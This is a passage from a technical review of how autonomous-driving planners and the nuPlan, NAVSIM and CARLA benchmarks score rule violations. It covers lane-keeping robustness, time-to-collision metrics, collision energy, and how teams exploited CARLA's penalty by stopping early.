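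Halder and colleagues say $w$ is straightforward to tune because it requires only the range of values the measured quantity can take. In their traffic tests, however, they set $w$ to 15 for every rule, whatever its units. The planning period has 15 steps, so for lane keeping each extra step of 0.2 seconds counts as much as another metre over the line.

This favours short, deep swerves. Suppose one swerve runs 0.3 metres over the line for 12 samples and another runs 1.5 metres over for 8. The penalty is 11 + 0.3 = 11.3 for the shallow swerve and 7 + 1.5 = 8.5 for the deep one. The planner would choose the shallow swerve only if $w$ were below 4.5.

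The formula also gives almost no weight to how far the car crosses the line early in a long violation. If the car is still 0.1 metres over the line at the tenth sample of an episode, the formula gives a value of at least 9.1. At the fifth sample, the car could have been up to 5.1 metres over, more than the width of the 4-metre lane, without raising that value. Other rules, such as avoiding collisions, would have to limit how far the car crosses.

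A third weakness is that the measure restarts from zero as soon as the car is back in its lane for one sample, and only the worst episode counts. A car that stays 1 metre over the line for 15 samples has a violation score of 15. If it returns to its lane for only the eighth sample, the violation splits into two episodes of 7 samples and the score drops to 7. That more than halves the score but reduces the time over the line by only a fifteenth. The comfort rule might favour a smoother path, but it ranks below lane keeping and can't outweigh the lower score.

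Schön and Lindemann object to any measure that merges space and time into one number. They call earlier combinations heuristics, because a single value doesn't show how large a spatial disturbance and time shift the trajectory could undergo together without breaking the rule. They propose keeping the whole set of best trade-offs between the two. But their definition covers only rules that hold. If the trajectory already breaks the rule, the set is empty, because even zero disturbance leaves the rule broken. A planner must still pick one trajectory, so someone has to decide how to weigh metres against seconds.

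The new measure requires more calculation than the standard one, with about 100 lookups of the lane margin per trajectory instead of 16, although the software stores values it has already computed. Scoring the lane rule takes 1.64 microseconds per trajectory instead of 0.87. A planning cycle takes 377 milliseconds instead of 355, an increase of only 6%, because most of the time goes into evaluating the underlying conditions. With either measure, computing a plan on the team's workstation takes longer than the 200 milliseconds for which the car follows it. Duration-severity takes almost the same time as the standard measure, at 0.89 microseconds per trajectory and 356 milliseconds per cycle.

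### The case against averaging

Halder and colleagues reject the average excess because of how it handles rules with several parts, although it separated the trajectories just as well and takes less computation. Measures such as the power mean replace the minimum with the same kind of average in "and" as well as in "always". Suppose a rule has two conditions, and a trajectory scores −100 on one and 0.1 on the other. Standard robustness is −100. A plain average counts the satisfied condition as zero and returns −50, which understates the violation of the first condition. A power mean with the exponent of 2 used in the traffic tests returns −71.

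The penalty for leaving the lane depends on how the rule is written, even when its meaning stays the same. In the overtaking example, the team writes the rule as two conditions, one for each lane line. A car 1 metre over the left line is well inside the right one, so the average is −0.5. In the intersection scenario, the team writes the rule as a single condition on the smaller margin, and the same position scores −1, twice the penalty.

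Averaging over "and" is meant to prevent masking. Suppose a trajectory misses one condition by 100 and another by 90. If the planner then finds a way to satisfy the second, standard robustness stays at −100, but the average improves from −95 to −50, so the planner is rewarded for the progress.

The objection does not apply to measures that average only over time. Halder and Althoff's 2022 planner sums the excess over time for "always" but keeps the minimum for "and", so the rule with scores of −100 and 0.1 still gets −100 at that instant. The sum also counts every episode and does not restart when the car touches its lane. The 2026 comparison omits this measure, which would have been the most useful one to compare with space-left-time because it shares the advantage the team claims for its new measure.

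The 2022 method is limited by its search algorithm, which requires costs that add up along a trajectory. The 2026 planner samples whole trajectories and scores each one, so it can use any measure, including the worst instant, an average or a sum.

### Sorting violations into bands

Both planners rank rules in strict order, so a difference of 0.001 on a higher rule can outweigh a difference between 100 and 2 on a lower one. Halder and colleagues avoid this by sorting each rule's cost into numbered bands and having the planner compare only the band numbers. Band 0 is full compliance, the middle bands cover fixed ranges, and the last band has no upper limit.

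In the overtaking example, avoiding collisions comes first, making progress second and lane keeping third.

| Path | Collision band | Progress band | Lane band | Combined number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but does not fully return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Passes, stays out, makes most progress | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane, makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
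| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The combined number is 32 times the collision band, plus 4 times the progress band, plus the lane band. The lane band is at most 3, so it always adds less than one step of progress, which adds 4. Progress and lane together always add less than 32, the value of one collision step. The planner can therefore minimise a single whole number and still follow the strict order of the rules, which a weighted sum of ungraded penalties cannot guarantee.

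Optimising the combined number takes much less computing than the usual method, which optimises one rule at a time, starting with the most important, and holds each result fixed while it optimises the next. In the 1,750 traffic scenarios, the usual method took 4.9 seconds on average, compared with 0.38 seconds for the combined number. The usual method found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. Where it did find one, the two methods gave nearly identical results.

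The bands also change which path ranks best. Without them, the third path in the table would be the best of the five, because it makes slightly more progress than the first two and progress ranks above lane keeping. The car would stay outside its lane to gain a little distance. With bands, the first three paths tie on progress, so the choice among them depends on lane keeping. Halder and colleagues call such a reversal an "order inversion" and treat it as an error to keep small, although here it produces the sensible choice.

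They measured the effect in a simplified problem, in which a point moves along a line for eight steps with one ranked rule for each step. In one example with six bands per rule, including band 0, the solution broke the second rule more than necessary, which let it satisfy the third rule when the exact solution could not. The extra violation averaged 0.9 per rule, on a scale where the bands covered costs up to 10. Across 10,000 random versions of the problem, the average error fell as the number of bands increased.

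More bands bring the result closer to the exact strict order, but the team wanted to avoid that order's sensitivity to tiny differences. The test therefore can't show how wide the bands should be. In the traffic scenarios, the team used 32 bands for most rules, counting band 0, and chose the range of costs for each by hand.

Reducing a violation within a band does not improve a plan's score on that rule. If the lane bands were half a metre wide and the measure were the peak, a car 5 centimetres over the line would tie with one 45 centimetres over, and the planner could move the car to the band's outer edge to satisfy a lower-ranked rule such as comfort. The measure would still be sensitive to small differences at the boundary between two bands, where the difference between 49.9 and 50.1 centimetres would outweigh every lower-ranked rule. If a boundary lay between 3.005 and 3.006, the bands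 would not fix the original problem.

The last band has no upper limit, so once a violation reaches it, making the violation worse doesn't change its score on that rule. For collisions, the team uses only two bands, hit or no hit, though it notes that other divisions are possible. If a crash is unavoidable, all crashes therefore tie on the collision rule. The planner then chooses among them by the lower-ranked rules, and impact speed matters only if one of those rules depends on it.

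## Clearance to other vehicles: time exposed and shortfall accumulated

Unlike lane lines, other vehicles move, so a gap in metres is a poor guide to how soon two vehicles could collide. If a car is 10 metres behind another and closing at 1 m/s, its driver has ten seconds to react, but only one second if it is closing at 10 m/s. Motional's clearance rules partly allow for this by requiring larger gaps at higher speeds, but they use the car's own speed rather than the closing speed.

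Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their present speed and path. *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022) credits it to Hayward in 1972. For a car driving at speed $v$ behind a leader at speed $v_{\text{lead}}$, with a gap of $d$ metres between them,

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v - v_{\text{lead}}} \;\text{ if } v > v_{\text{lead}}, \quad \text{and } \infty \text{ otherwise}$$

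Time-to-collision assumes constant speeds, so it misses tailgating. If one car is 5 metres behind another and both travel at 30 m/s, the time-to-collision is infinite, but the time headway, which is the gap divided by the following car's speed, is only 0.17 seconds. *Probabilistic Uncertainty-Aware Risk Spot Detector for Naturalistic Driving* (2023) explains that headway covers the case where the leader suddenly stops, while time-to-collision covers the case where both cars continue as they are.

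Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* that time-to-collision is infinite in many crossing scenes at intersections if vehicles are treated as single points. Two points on crossing paths almost never reach the crossing at exactly the same time, so a very near miss can look perfectly safe.

### Minderhoud and Bovy's two metrics

Suppose a rule requires the time-to-collision to stay above a threshold $\tau^*$, such as 3 seconds. The excess is then a shortfall in seconds, $e(t) = \max(0,\, \tau^* - \text{TTC}(t))$. In 2001, Minderhoud and Bovy turned this kind of rule into two metrics, time exposed (TET) and time integrated (TIT):

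$$\text{TET} = \int_0^T \mathbf{1}[\text{TTC}(t) < \tau^*]\,dt, \qquad \text{TIT} = \int_0^T \max(0,\; \tau^* - \text{TTC}(t))\,dt$$

Time exposed is the duration, and time integrated is the integrated excess, which is in seconds squared because it adds up a shortfall in seconds over driving time in seconds.

Minderhoud and Bovy used the metrics to assess driver-support systems in simulated traffic. By these metrics, traffic with some designs of automatic cruise control was more dangerous than traffic without them. Minderhoud and Bovy also suggested changing the threshold when more advanced and safer systems became available.

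The two metrics can rank the same routes differently. Dijkstra and Drolenga (2008), in *Safety effects of route choice in a road network*, simulated six routes between two points in a made-up town. In their first simulation, route 5 had the highest time exposed per vehicle, 1.14 against 1.10 for route 2, but route 2 had the highest time integrated, 0.26 against 0.21 for route 5. Route 2 passes two pedestrian crossings, where cars closed in on others that had stopped for pedestrians, causing short but severe conflicts. Route 5 has no such crossings, but its riskier intersections produced longer conflicts.

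### Four seconds at 2.5, or one second at 1

Suppose the threshold is 3 seconds, and one car approaches its leader with a time-to-collision of 2.5 seconds for 4 seconds, while another does so at 1 second for 1 second.

| | 2.5 s for 4 s | 1 s for 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Time exposed (s) | 4 | 1 |
| Time integrated (s²) | 2 | 2 |
| Worst shortfall (s) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Squared shortfall (s³) | 1 | 4 |

Time integrated cannot separate them, and the other metrics disagree about which is worse.

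Suppose both cars are initially closing on a leader at 10 m/s, with gaps of 25 and 10 metres. To avoid contact by steady braking, a car closing at speed $c$ with a gap $d$ must slow down relative to its leader at $c^2/(2d)$, which is 2 m/s² for the first car and 5 m/s² for the second. *A microsimulation approach for the impact assessment* (2020) counts a required braking rate above 3.35 m/s² as a potential conflict, so only the second car would be in one.

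If both drivers take one second to react, which is about the human average, the second car hits the car ahead before its driver can brake, while the first still has 15 metres left and can stop closing the gap by braking at 3.3 m/s².

Steering gives the same ranking. The second car has a quarter of the first car's exposure, but its collision is much harder to avoid. *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (2026) criticises time-to-collision for treating risk as one-dimensional, and proposes measuring the smallest constant relative acceleration, in any direction, that would prevent the collision. If moving 2 metres sideways is enough, that acceleration is at most 0.64 m/s² for the first car and at most 4 m/s² for the second.

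### One bad moment or many chances

The main argument for scoring the worst instant is that a crash takes only one moment. Van der Horst's *Time related measures for modelling risk in driver behaviour* uses the minimum time-to-collision to separate normal encounters between road users from critical ones. If the minimum is above zero, there was no collision.

The argument for accumulation is that every second spent close to another vehicle is another chance for something unforeseen to happen, such as a sudden stop or a sensor fault. Suppose such events happen at random, at a rate of $\lambda$ per second, and an event at a time-to-collision of $\tau$ leads to a crash with probability $q(\tau)$. As long as the risk is small, the probability of a crash is approximately

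$$\lambda \int_0^T q(\text{TTC}(t))\,dt$$

This accumulates crash probability instead of seconds of shortfall. Time exposed measures this total correctly if $q$ is the same everywhere below the threshold and zero above it. Time integrated is correct if $q$ grows in proportion to the shortfall. If $q$ rises steeply as the gap closes, the worst moments contribute almost all of the risk, so the worst shortfall is a good guide, though two equally bad moments are still riskier than one.

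In the example, the 4-second approach is more dangerous only if an unforeseen event at 2.5 seconds is more than a quarter as likely to end in a crash as one at 1 second. If the event is a driver looking away for one second, the 4-second approach is not more dangerous, because only the driver at 2.5 seconds can still brake in time. If the event is the leader braking hard, the comparison also depends on the headway.

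### Evidence from crashes

Researchers could settle the question by recording how many seconds drivers spend at each time-to-collision and how often a crash follows. Crashes are so rare that this would take an enormous amount of driving, and recent studies have tested near-miss measures in other ways.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested four existing measures as warning signals in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*. The warning goes off as soon as the measure reaches a set level, so it depends on the worst instant so far. They used 180 sequences leading to crashes or near-crashes and 129 safe ones from the 100-Car study, which recorded about 2 million miles of ordinary driving. They repeated the test on crashes from a larger study, SHRP2.

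| Measure | Score, 100-Car | Score, SHRP2 | Warning time, 100-Car (s) | Warning time, SHRP2 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional time-to-collision | 80.1 | 52.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Unusually small gap for the conditions | 82.8 | 76.5 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| The team's own learned score | 97.1 | 85.9 | 4.3 | 6.0 |

The score shows how well a measure avoids false alarms while catching at least 90% of the dangerous sequences, and 100 means no false alarms. The warning times are averages at settings where at least 90% of warnings were correct. The second measure, from *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2026), compares each gap with normal gaps in similar conditions.

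Time-to-collision thus did far worse on the second dataset, even in a version that covers sideways movement. This is evidence against relying on its momentary value alone, but not evidence for accumulating it over time, because the team tested neither time-exposed nor time-integrated time-to-collision.

*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study by a team mostly at Google, counts episodes of hard braking. It compares braking data from September 2025 with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 stretches of road in California and 65,500 in Virginia. Stretches with more hard braking per mile also had more crashes, after the team allowed for factors such as road type, lanes and ramps. Assuming the team used natural logarithms, doubling the braking rate goes with about 17% more crashes in Virginia but only 1.4% more in California. Both results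 are statistically significant, but the California effect is so small that the count would hardly help to predict crashes there.

The Google study also compares roads rather than individual manoeuvres. Hard braking may indicate a dangerous junction, but a planner designed to minimise it would be penalised for braking hard in an emergency.

*Simulating the Unseen* (2025), a position paper on crash prediction, argues that near-miss measures are reliable for ranking severity but not for estimating absolute risk. Many approaches with a time-to-collision below 1.5 seconds end safely, and the correlation between near misses and crashes varies with the threshold, setting and study design. Some researchers extrapolate from near misses to crashes using extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events, but the paper objects that this relies on strong, hard-to-check assumptions about the extremes.

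The best measure also depends on the type of encounter. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026), a review of 56 sources, concludes that no single measure is valid everywhere. It considers one-dimensional time-to-collision suitable when one vehicle follows another. For crossing paths, it recommends two-dimensional time-to-collision or post-encroachment time, which is the time between one road user leaving a spot and the next one reaching it. But post-encroachment time can be observed only after the event.

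So the crash data do not settle whether the long approach or the short one is worse. The physics of braking and steering suggests that the short one is worse, at least when one car follows another.

### How the threshold changes the ranking

Studies use thresholds from below 1 second up to 4 seconds. In the example, the choice of threshold can reverse the ranking:

| Threshold (s) | Time exposed (s): long, short approach | Time integrated (s²): long, short approach | Worst shortfall (s): long, short approach |
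|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1.5 | 0, 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |
| 3 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 0.5, 2 |
| 4 | 4, 1 | 6, 3 | 1.5, 3 |

The two approaches tie on the time integrated measure only when the threshold is exactly 3 seconds. The short approach is worse at thresholds between 1 and 3 seconds, and the long approach is worse above 3 seconds. A designer who raises the threshold to be more cautious therefore reduces the penalty for brief, very close approaches relative to long, mild ones. The long approach never has the larger worst shortfall, whatever the threshold.

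*Can listening to more neighbours help CAVs be faster and safer?* (2023) uses a threshold of 1.5 seconds for human drivers and 0.75 seconds for connected automated vehicles. A value between the two counts as a violation for a human driver but not for an automated vehicle. The lower threshold may be fair if automated vehicles react faster, but it means that replacing human drivers with automated vehicles can improve the score even if every vehicle moves as before.

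### Averages over traffic and sums over neighbours

Averaging over a dataset can hide dangerous driving. In *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022) checked human drivers in Waymo's public data against the rule of keeping three seconds behind the vehicle in front, measured as headway rather than time-to-collision. For each frame, they divided the actual distance by the distance the car would travel in three seconds, and they scored the frame 1 if no vehicle was within that distance. Averaged over frames, vehicles and scenarios, the score was 0.867.

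This average could describe drivers who all follow slightly too closely, or a mixture of careful drivers and tailgaters. Suppose a driver follows with a headway of 0.6 seconds for 4 of 20 frames and has a clear road for the other 16. The average is 0.84, the same as for a constant headway of 2.52 seconds. Bogdoll and colleagues therefore also published the distribution across drivers, in which more than half kept the rule strictly and hardly any averaged below 0.4. But each driver's figure is still an average over frames, so the two drivers in the example would look the same.

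*A microsimulation approach for the impact assessment* adds up time integrated over all vehicles, which avoids this dilution, but the total grows with traffic. Dijkstra and Drolenga also divided their totals by the number of vehicles to compare roads. At junctions they first halved the totals, because each conflict appears in both vehicles' records.

A planner faces a similar choice when several vehicles are near its car. If it adds up their shortfalls below a threshold of 3 seconds, five vehicles at 2.5 seconds score 2.5 and one vehicle at 1 second scores 2, so the planner would accept one severe threat to avoid five mild ones. Using only the worst shortfall prevents this, but then increasing the distance to the other vehicles doesn't improve the score.

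People seem to concentrate on the worst threat when avoiding collisions. *Body and mind* (2022), a model of how pedestrians move, uses only the shortest time-to-collision. It cites virtual-reality experiments in which people tended to look at one of the figures most likely to collide with them before stepping around it. A computer, however, can track more vehicles at once.

### When the vehicles touch

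Both of Minderhoud and Bovy's metrics can rank a crash as better than a near miss. Suppose a car runs into its leader without braking, and its time-to-collision falls steadily from 3 seconds to 0. With a threshold of 3 seconds, the car's time exposed is 3 seconds and its time integrated is 4.5 s². Another car starts 20 metres behind its leader, closing at 10 m/s, and brakes so that its time-to-collision stays at 2 seconds for 5 seconds. It ends up 1.6 metres behind, closing at 0.8 m/s. This car scores worse on both metrics, with 5 seconds and 5 s², although it does not crash.

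Dijkstra and Drolenga count a conflict only when the time-to-collision rises back above the threshold, so their count may miss an approach that ends in a crash.

The worst shortfall does rank the crash as worse, but it is the same for every crash. At constant speeds, a crash at 2 m/s and one at 30 m/s have the same time exposed, time integrated and worst shortfall. Once contact is unavoidable, none of the three measures gives the planner a reason to reduce the impact speed.

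Scoring a crash by its kinetic energy, as Censi and colleagues do for unavoidable collisions with people, gives the planner a reason to keep braking even when it can no longer prevent the crash. Energy grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 10 to 7 m/s before the impact roughly halves the score.

For two moving vehicles, the formula needs care. Dijkstra and Drolenga score a potential rear-end collision by subtracting one vehicle's kinetic energy from the other's:

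$$\text{PCE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(m_1 v_1^2 - m_2 v_2^2\right)$$

If a 1,500-kilogram car at 30 m/s hits an identical one at 25 m/s, this gives 206 kilojoules. But if the cars stay together after the impact, the crash itself absorbs only about 9 kilojoules, because the closing speed is just 5 m/s. With a 15-tonne lorry in front instead, the formula gives a negative energy. A better formula for vehicles that stay together is

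$$E = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{m_1 + m_2}\,(v_1 - v_2)^2$$

An alternative is Delta-V, each road user's change in velocity in the crash. *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (2023) describes it as a significant energy-based measure. If the car hits the lorry and the two stay together, the car's speed changes by 4.5 m/s and the lorry's by only 0.5 m/s, so Delta-V also shows that the crash is more severe for the car.

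Collision energy is zero for every near miss, so it cannot replace a clearance metric. A designer could rank it above clearance, so that clearance decides only between trajectories with equal collision energy, usually zero. Under a strict ranking, however, a harmless bump at parking speed would be worse than passing 10 centimetres from a cyclist at 70 km/h. A tolerance for very low energies would solve this problem for contact between vehicles, but few designers would want one for contact with people.

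The choice of whose energy to count also matters. Dijkstra and Drolenga assign the larger share to the lighter vehicle, since it has to absorb more. Suppose a planner minimised only its own car's share, and the car weighed 1,500 kilograms and could not avoid a collision at 10 m/s. Hitting a stationary 500-kilogram vehicle would score half as much as hitting a stationary vehicle of the car's own weight, so the planner would steer towards the lighter vehicle, whose occupants have less protection.

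## Driving benchmarks: how nuPlan, NAVSIM and CARLA score violations

A public benchmark has to reduce a whole drive to one score so that research teams can compare their driving systems. Motional's benchmark nuPlan recreates scenes from 1,300 hours of recorded driving in four cities. NAVSIM draws on the same recordings but tests plans only four seconds long. The Leaderboard for the CARLA driving simulator tests systems on virtual routes that average around 10 km. All three multiply the score by a penalty factor for serious violations. In nuPlan and NAVSIM, lesser violations lower a weighted average, so each can reduce the score by no more than a fixed share.

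### nuPlan: average overspeed and two thresholds

nuPlan's speed-limit score is an integrated excess. The benchmark's documentation, *nuplan-devkit* by patk (2023), defines it for a scenario of $T$ seconds as

$$s = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\int_0^T e(t)\,dt}{2.23\,T}\right)$$

with the excess in m/s. The constant is about 8 km/h, so a car that stays 8 km/h over the limit throughout scores 0. Scenarios last up to 15 seconds. At that length, the score reaches 0 once the car has gained 33 metres over driving at the limit, however it gained them. Of the cars in the first speeding example, B (30 km/h over for 3 seconds) would score 0.25 and C (four bursts at 10 km/h over) 0.34. Constant driving at 5 km/h over would score 0.38.

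This score has a weight of 4 out of 16 in nuPlan's average. Progress, measured against the distance the human driver covered, has a weight of 5. If the human averaged 10 m/s for 15 seconds, each metre gained by speeding adds 0.002 to the final score through the progress score and subtracts 0.007 through the speed-limit score. Speeding to make progress would raise the final score only if the human had averaged less than 2.8 m/s.

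For the rule against driving into oncoming traffic, nuPlan measures how far the car's centre moves against the traffic flow within any one second. Up to 2 metres scores 1, more than 6 metres scores 0, and anything in between scores 0.5. A summary table in the documentation gives this score a weight of 5 in the average, but the written rules multiply the whole result by the score.

nuPlan's rule on wrong-way driving measures distance per second, so it penalises speed rather than duration. A car can drive on the wrong side at 1.9 m/s for the entire scenario and keep full marks, while one second at 7 m/s reduces the total score to zero. This favours creeping past an obstacle, whereas the minimum-violation planners of 2013 scored the time spent in the wrong lane, which favours passing quickly.

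nuPlan lets a car extend up to 30 centimetres outside the drivable area, because the box it draws around the car is slightly too large. If any corner of the box is farther out than that in a single frame, the total score is zero. A car that is 31 centimetres over the edge for a tenth of a second therefore scores zero, while one that is 29 centimetres over for 15 seconds loses no points.

nuPlan's collision rule also ignores severity. The software calculates the energy of each collision the car is responsible for, but the score depends only on how many there are and what the car hit. One collision with an object such as a traffic cone halves the total. A second such collision, or any with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, reduces it to zero.

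Because so many violations bring the total to zero, a hesitant planner can score well. nuPlan also gives zero to a car that covers less than a fifth of the human's distance, but a car that covers 21% and then stops can score 0.75 if it meets every other condition. Even if driving on would otherwise earn a perfect score, stopping has the higher expected score once the chance of a violation that brings the total to zero exceeds 25%.

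### NAVSIM: half a metre for two seconds

NAVSIM's second version, which Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, uses an "extended" score with nine terms:

$$\text{NC} \cdot \text{DAC} \cdot \text{DDC} \cdot \text{TLC} \cdot \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 5\,\text{EP} + 2\,\text{LK} + 2\,\text{HC} + 2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

The four multipliers cover collisions, the drivable area, driving direction and traffic lights. The average combines time-to-collision, progress, lane keeping and two comfort terms. None of these nine metrics covers the speed limit, which nuPlan does score.

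The lane-keeping term (LK) is 0 if the car's centre stays more than 0.5 metres from the nearest lane centreline for more than 2 seconds continuously, and 1 otherwise. An earlier version, in *Hydra-MDP++* (2025), penalised any momentary deviation. Cao and colleagues added the time condition so that the term would not penalise decisive lane changes but would still fail a car that lingers between two lanes. NAVSIM's documentation page *The Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS)* says the term is switched off at intersections, where the mapped centrelines often don't match the markings. The developers of Autoware, an open-source driving system, kept both limits in their version, described in the Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics*.

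To meet the condition, a violation has to exceed a distance tolerance and a time tolerance at once. Four made-up plans show the effect, where the excess is the distance beyond the half-metre tolerance.

| Position during the 4-second plan | Time beyond 0.5 m (s) | Integrated excess (m·s) | LK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m off centre throughout | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 m off centre for 2 s | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1 |
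| 0.6 m off centre for 1.9 s, 0.5 m for 0.2 s, 0.6 m for 1.9 s | 3.8 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 0.6 m off centre for 2.1 s | 2.1 | 0.21 | 0 |

If the car is 1.8 metres wide and the lane 3.5 metres, the second plan passes even though it takes the car 65 centimetres over the line, while the fourth fails even though it keeps the car entirely inside its lane. The third shows that a planner could avoid the penalty by moving the car 10 centimetres back towards the centre for a fifth of a second.

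The nearest centreline may not be the one in the car's own lane. On the same road, a car 0.3 metres over the line has the same lateral error under this term as a car 1.5 metres over, because the first is 1.15 metres from its own centreline and the second is 1.15 metres from the neighbouring one. If the car moves over completely, the error falls to zero. If the new lane carries oncoming traffic, only the driving-direction term can then penalise the car. That term uses nuPlan's thresholds, except at intersections.

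Each plan lasts only four seconds, so a departure that begins in the last two seconds is never penalised. NAVSIM then tests the planner again from several artificial starting positions, up to 2 metres to either side of where the human driver ended up. It gives more weight to starting positions near the end of the planner's own first plan. The timer restarts for each test, so a departure could last nearly two seconds at the end of the first plan and nearly two more at the start of the second without a penalty.

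Planners score lower on lane keeping when they have to recover from a bad starting position. Cao and colleagues include a March 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard, in which ten planners averaged between 79% and 96% on lane keeping in the first stage but only 41% to 60% in the second. Many second-stage scenes start the car more than half a metre off centre, and the planner has two seconds to bring it back.

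### Excusing what the human driver did

NAVSIM waives a penalty if the human driver in the recording scored zero on the same term. Cao and colleagues justify this with two scenes. In one, a truck hid a traffic light that was wrongly labelled red in the data, so the human appeared to run it. In the other, the human came close to a stationary car on a narrow turn, and the time-to-collision fell below the threshold although the manoeuvre was safe.

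The waiver doesn't depend on by how much or for how long the human broke the rule. If the human was just over half a metre off centre for just over two seconds, the planner can stay between two lanes for the whole plan and still get the full lane-keeping score.

The three-step score for driving direction produces a stranger result, because the waiver applies only when the human scores 0. A human who passes an obstacle at 7 m/s in the oncoming lane scores 0, so a planner that does the same gets full marks. A human who passes at 4 m/s scores 0.5, so a planner that copies this slower pass has its total halved.

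Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may hide important failures, since human driving is not always safe. Small changes to the filter can also alter results. NAVSIM's changelog lists a September 2025 correction to how the filter fed into the combined score. *DriveWLA* (2026), which presents a newer planner, states that it uses the corrected version and that the filter applies to every term except the consistency of successive plans.

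Cao and colleagues validated the two-stage test by comparing its scores with nuPlan's for 83 planners. The two-stage scores explained 80% of the variation in nuPlan's, against 70% for the best single-stage test. They had to leave out lane keeping, traffic lights and one comfort term because nuPlan has no equivalent for them, so the result does not support the half-metre, two-second rule in particular. They do not claim that the score predicts performance on real roads.

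In the March 2026 snapshot, caution seems to raise scores on NAVSIM too. The planner LTFv6 averaged 84% on progress in the first stage and 90% in the second, and scored 31.9 overall. ZTRS averaged only 67% and 64% but scored 48.1, largely because it left the drivable area far less often. A car that starts at rest and never moves can score 0.69 on a plan, since progress makes up only 5 of the 16 points and NAVSIM has no minimum distance like nuPlan's. PDM-Closed, which has access to the true positions of other road users, had the highest overall score, 56.6. It failed the test of consistency between successive plans in about two-thirds of cases, but failing that test lowers the score by at most an eighth.

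### CARLA: why stopping at 6.7 km beats finishing

CARLA's driving score for a route is the percentage completed multiplied by an infraction penalty. Until March 2025, Leaderboard 2.0 calculated that penalty by multiplying together one factor for each infraction. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* set the factor for each type of infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.7 for running a red light. Running two red lights therefore multiplied the score by 0.49. The factor for a collision was the same at any impact speed.

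A product of this kind can make it worthwhile to stop early. Suppose infractions occur at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per kilometre and each multiplies the score by $p$. After $d$ kilometres, the number of infractions follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda d$, and the average of $p$ raised to that number is $e^{-\lambda(1-p)d}$. On a route of length $L$, the expected score is therefore

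$$\frac{d}{L}\,e^{-\lambda(1-p)\,d}$$

The expected score is highest at $d = 1/(\lambda(1-p))$. With 0.5 infractions per kilometre and a factor of 0.7, this distance is $1/0.15 \approx 6.7$ km. On a 10 km route, a car that stops there has an expected score of 0.245, compared with 0.223 for one that finishes.

Completion grows in proportion to distance, while the penalty compounds. Going from 1 to 2 km doubles the completed distance, but going from 9 to 10 km adds only 11%, and penalties reduce the expected score by about 14% for each extra kilometre. A better driver, with 0.25 infractions per kilometre, has no reason to stop because its expected score would peak at 13.3 km, beyond the end of the route.

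### How the 2024 entrants used it

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) reported this flaw in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* after entering that year's CARLA challenge. They summarise a driver by a coefficient $I$, the factor by which infractions multiply the score for each kilometre driven. If the car completes a fraction $x$ of a route $L$ kilometres long, the driving score is about $100\,x\,I^{xL}$. On their routes, which averaged 10.3 km, stopping early can raise the score whenever $I$ is below 0.907. A car that ran one red light every 3.6 km, with no other infractions, would be below that threshold.

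Their formula assumes that infractions are spread evenly along the route rather than occurring at random. For the driver in the example above, it puts the best stopping point at 5.6 km, compared with 6.7 km if infractions occur at random. Randomness raises the average score because some runs have unusually few infractions, and those runs score very well.

Their own system, TransFuser++, had an estimated $I$ of 0.43, which meant stopping after 1.18 km. Because the figures were estimates, they had the car stop after 1.5 km instead. They measured the effect on 20 long validation routes, running each version three times.

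| TransFuser++, trained on all towns | Route completed (%) | Infraction penalty | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on | 68.5 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Stops early | 11.5 | 0.43 | 5.10 |

The same driving system scored five times as high by stopping after a sixth of the distance. When one town was withheld from training, stopping raised the score from 1.08 to 3.73.

The team that won the challenge's camera-and-sensor track did the same. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CarLLaVA*, describe a system that stops after a set distance, once its steering is nearly straight so that it doesn't block an intersection and get hit. They tried several distances on the official server:

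| Stopping distance (m) | Official score |
|---|---|
| 1,300 | 3.93 |
| 1,800 | 4.49 |
| 2,100 | 6.87 |
| 2,400 | 6.35 |

The last two scores are too close to separate. Renz and colleagues resubmitted the system three times at each of those distances. The averages were 5.87 and 5.8, and identical submissions differed by as much as 1.5 points. The difference in score between stopping at 1,300 metres and at 2,100 metres exceeds both this noise and the 1.7 points between the winner and the runner-up. Choosing when to stop could therefore affect the ranking as much as driving well.

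Zimmerlin and colleagues observe that no good entry completed more than about 18% of the routes, and conclude that all of them stopped early, "either explicitly or implicitly". "Implicitly" is broad enough to include a car that got stuck, which also has low completion, though its makers may never have intended it to stop.

The incentive to stop early depends on route length. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes of about 150 metres each, stopping early would raise the score only if each kilometre driven cut it by more than 99.8%. TransFuser++ scored 84 on Bench2Drive and 5 on the long routes under the same formula.

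### The 2025 formula

CARLA changed the penalty in March 2025. Its announcement says that entrants were no longer trying to complete the route but to find "the best possible moment to stop". The routes stayed the same, but CARLA advises against comparing old scores with new ones. Under Leaderboard 2.1, each infraction of type $j$ adds a coefficient $c_j$ to a sum, and with $n_j$ infractions of each type the penalty is

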